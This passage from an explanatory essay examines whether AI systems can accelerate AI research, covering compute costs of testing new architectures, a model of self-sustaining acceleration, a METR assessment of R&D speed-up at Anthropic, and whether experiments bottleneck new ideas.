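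Whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an insight in the sense used here depends on what people can do with it. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", so knowing that it is true may change their work less than the method of proof does. It will take longer than a few weeks to find out whether that method helps with other problems.

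These achievements also don't show that AI can find the insights that AI research may lack. People had already stated the Riemann hypothesis exactly, and a computer can check a formal proof wherever the idea came from. A better learning algorithm has no such exact specification, and the usual test is to train a model with it. If a company tried 4,000 ideas for new architectures, using 10²² operations on each, it would need 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40 percent of the most that Anthropic says it has typically used for a frontier model. At 10²⁴ operations each, it would need 40 times that maximum.

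AI systems have already improved parts of AI development where results can be scored quickly, as AlphaEvolve did with Google's scheduling. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with this kind of work than with architectures, and they show why the gains might stall. If training consisted of two processes that each used 50 units of compute, and AI made one of them ten times more efficient, the total would fall from 100 to 55. Even if that process then needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient as before, unless AI also improved the other process.

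### Whether experiments limit what ideas can deliver

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI's contribution to research is large enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, without more people or chips. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

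- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort, which they put at about 1
- the increase in research effort from one more point on the index
- the increase in index points from more efficient algorithms, which they put at about 6.5

The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them roughly nine times as productive over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was probably too high, but also that the productivity gain per point had been rising.

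Stronger evidence of acceleration appeared two months later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

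If experiments were a strict bottleneck, extra research labour would achieve almost nothing without extra compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules this out, because labour growth had accelerated while compute growth hadn't. He still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later, when AI supplies far more labour. Even without a self-sustaining acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

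Better ideas may also need more compute before they are any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until T grows. An AI system that produced a century's worth of such ideas overnight would still have to wait for the chips.

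But people may have found mostly ideas of this kind because compute was growing quickly, which gave them reason to look for ways to use it. If compute stopped growing, they and their AI systems would have more reason to look for ideas that work at a fixed scale. Sutskever pointed out that many important ideas took little compute to discover. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, though most of the transformer's advantage appeared later.

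Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experiments, using changes in the prices of both, but their results were inconclusive. A company could test this most directly by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could start by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
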